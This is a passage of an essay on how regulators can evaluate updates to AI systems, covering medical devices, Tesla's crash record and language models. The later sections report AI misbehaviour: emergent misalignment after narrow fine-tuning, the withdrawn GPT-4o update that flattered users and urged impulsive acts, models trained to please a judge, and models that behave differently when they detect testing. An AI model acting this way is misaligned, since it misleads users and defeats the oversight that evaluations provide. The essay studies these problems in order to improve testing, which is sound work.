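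When most updates were good, this protection lowered the average sensitivity patients received. Approving everything gave them an average of 92.2%, almost 10 points more than the careful rule, which had to wait for evidence. All the methods that approved updates ended that simulation at about 95%, so the difference came mainly from delay. A regulator that expects a developer's updates to be good will therefore prefer a looser rule, but when it approves the rule it can't know whether they will be.

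The three researchers doubt that an automatic rule can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest running it for a couple of years at a time, with a comprehensive review by human experts between runs. In their *Rejoinder to Discussions* (2021), they agreed with critics that much more work was needed to find out whether such rules can run safely in practice. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* observed that real updates to clinical prediction models had generally been one-off, so the evidence on long series of updates came mostly from simulations.

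### Testing again on the same cases

These error rates apply when each update is tested on new cases, but labelled medical data are expensive. A developer that reuses a test set learns something about it from every result.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploits the reuse of test data. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 cases and continued in the same direction whenever one passed. With an ordinary test at a 10% error rate, at least one worse model passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that the area under the curve had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

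The corrected procedures kept the chance of a wrong approval to 10%. The developer learns only whether an update passed, not its score, and the permitted error is divided among all the tests that could follow. More efficient versions return a successful update's share of the error to the remaining tests, which helps when updates are good. In a simulation with 15 tests on 800 cases, a standard Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average, while the most efficient method approved 5.5.

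That method requires the developer to write down, before testing starts, exactly how it would retrain the model if it learned nothing from the results. The more closely the real updates follow this procedure, the less correction they need. Manufacturers with an FDA change plan already describe their retraining in advance, so they could adopt the method with little extra paperwork. Adopting it would be harder for a developer whose next model may have a completely different design.

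### When the test data change too

A developer that collects new test cases avoids overfitting to the old ones, but then the model and the test cases change at the same time. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), by five FDA researchers, proposes three measurements to separate the effects of the two changes.

"Learning" is the new model's score on the new data minus the old model's score on the same data. Suppose the old model scored 0.6 last year and the new model scores 0.8 this year. If the old model also scores 0.8 on this year's data, learning is zero, and the whole improvement came from easier cases. If it still scores 0.6, learning is 0.2.

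"Potential" is the old model's score on the old data minus its score on the new data. A high value means the new cases are harder for the old model, perhaps because a hospital has started to treat a different group of patients. "Retention" is an average of the new model's scores on earlier test sets, weighted toward recent ones. It comes closest to measuring whether a competence has survived, if the earlier patients still resemble people the device has to serve.

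Burgon and colleagues tested the measurements on a model that classifies X-rays, using simulated changes in the patient population. When two new populations arrived in quick succession, the model scored highest when potential was lowest, so the high score came more from easier data than from a better model. When the researchers froze most of the model to limit how much it could change, retention stayed fairly stable but performance on new patients declined. A rule requiring every version to keep its old scores in full could have the same effect.

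A changing population also weakens the approval rules. In one of the simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon, changes over time made each version look better in some periods and worse in others, so results from one period poorly predicted the next. Average sensitivity was 68.7% under the rule that compares a candidate with every approved version, lower than the 71.2% from leaving the original in place.

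*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method that gradually learns how readily to approve updates. The system can also abstain, so that a doctor could handle the case without it. It abstains more when performance often drops, and approves good updates quickly when conditions are stable. Feng derives a limit on the average error, but it holds only if the population changes by no more than a known amount at each step. A sudden change, such as a new disease, could break that assumption.

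### Harms that are too rare to test for

Serious crashes are harder to test for than brain bleeds, because a test set can contain hundreds of bleeds while a serious crash may occur only once in millions of kilometres. The Dutch authority reported no "relevant incidents" in about 24 million kilometres driven with Tesla's driver assistance, which illustrates how much a driving record can prove.

If incidents happen at a constant rate of r per million kilometres, the chance of seeing none in 24 million kilometres is e^(−24r). This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/24, or 0.125. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about one incident per 8 million kilometres. The true rate could be far lower, but this record isn't enough to establish that. The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, that the authority hears about all of them, and that future roads and drivers resemble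 past ones.

Now suppose that Tesla replaces the neural network, and the new version drives 2 million kilometres without an incident. The authority has to decide how much the old record still counts. A simple way to express the decision is:

n_eff = n_new + a × n_old

Here n_eff is the effective distance, and a is the weight, between 0 and 1, given to each old kilometre. The formula is a simplified version of what statisticians call a power prior.

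| Weight on old evidence (a) | Effective distance | 95% upper bound on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 million km | One per 0.67 million km |
| 0.1 | 4.4 million km | One per 1.5 million km |
| 0.5 | 14 million km | One per 4.7 million km |
| 1 | 26 million km | One per 8.7 million km |

Anyone who certifies an artifact in the strictest sense sets *a* to 0, because the old record belongs to a version that no longer runs. Someone who certifies a competence and believes it survives updates sets *a* close to 1. The same 26 million kilometres can therefore support claims that differ by a factor of 13. With no incidents on either version, the crash record can't show which weight is right.

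The weight has to come from other evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists the past behaviour of similar software as evidence engineers can use to assess reliability, but somebody must still judge how similar the software is. The weight could be near 1 for a new screen layout and near 0 for a network trained from scratch. For changes in between, the authority could look at events common enough to count, such as hard braking or drivers taking over. If the rates of these events had barely changed after the last ten updates of the same kind, a high weight would be easier to defend.

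A single weight for the old evidence is still crude, because an update might leave motorway driving unchanged but make roundabouts more dangerous. The authority should also set the weight before anyone sees the new results. A company with a clean record will want the old evidence to count in full, while one whose previous version had several crashes will argue that the new version is a different product.

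Frequent updates make the problem worse. Suppose each version drives 2 million kilometres before the next replaces it, and the authority halves the weight of all earlier evidence with each update. The effective distance then never exceeds 4 million kilometres, however many years the cars have been on the road, so the upper bound on the incident rate can't fall below about one per 1.3 million kilometres. If earlier evidence gets no weight, the bound can't fall below one per 0.67 million. A developer that wants stronger evidence about rare crashes has to update less often, put more cars on the road or show that its updates preserve the relevant competence.

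### Updates that change unrelated behaviour

An update can pass a non-inferiority test and still damage something the test does not measure. The newer mammography program in the Norwegian study would have passed easily on average sensitivity, although 11 cancers lost their top score. Engineers can at least examine those 11 images for a pattern. With language models, the damage may appear in a task with no obvious connection to the update.

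Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as computer code with security holes, also behaved badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Fine-tuning the model on risky financial data raised the share of its answers that the researchers classed as misaligned from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

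The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal calculations while it generated text. Two versions of the method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original model's. But 24.2% and 20.8% of the answers in the first test were still misaligned. A regulator who checked only the honesty score would have concluded that the repaired model was better than the original.

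Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage is also worse on some questions than on others. A short test could therefore happen to include mostly unaffected questions. The researchers also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would do on particular questions afterwards. If this holds for other models and kinds of training, testers could use it to choose the questions most likely to reveal a problem.

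These experiments used training data that the researchers expected to cause trouble. Most fine-tuning does not use such data, so the experiments don't justify discarding old evidence after every update. But they undermine the assumption that training on one subject doesn't change behaviour on others, and a tester who checks only the intended change relies on that assumption.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

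In April 2025, an ordinary commercial update unintentionally made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

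OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of fresh data and of the model's memory of users. It had also started rewarding the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no release test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

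Users' approval was a poor measure of the problem, so more test cases would not have prevented it. People often like a model that agrees with them, so a non-inferiority test based on their ratings would probably have favoured the worse version. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good. A regulator could require a company to record its testers' objections and explain any decision to overrule them.

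The company could limit the damage because it still had the previous version. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday night as a temporary measure, and took about 24 hours to return fully to the old model. A developer that lets its model learn continually without saving versions would have no earlier version to restore.

### Judges and recognisable tests

Experts can mark a brain scan as showing a bleed or not, but a language model's answer may run to several paragraphs. Having doctors grade thousands of answers for every update would be expensive, so developers often use another language model as the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses the risks. Judges from different model families can share the same errors, and a judge can itself change between two tests. If a medical assistant scores 3 points higher after an update, the developer needs to know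 that the judge has not started giving higher scores to the same answers. Running the old and new judges on the same stored answers would help check this.

In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA suggests that manufacturers could retest modified devices against benchmarks, and asks how to evaluate a software agent that supervises another system. The paper does not specify the evidence needed for an update that a judge has selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any such update they make under a change plan. This would be slower, but it would prevent a developer from training a model to score well with a judge and then using the same judge to prove that the model had improved.

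A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it does with real users. This complicates comparisons between versions, because a newer model may be better at detecting the test. Part of the evidence should therefore come from tasks that look like ordinary use, and testers should keep some of these tasks secret from the developer.
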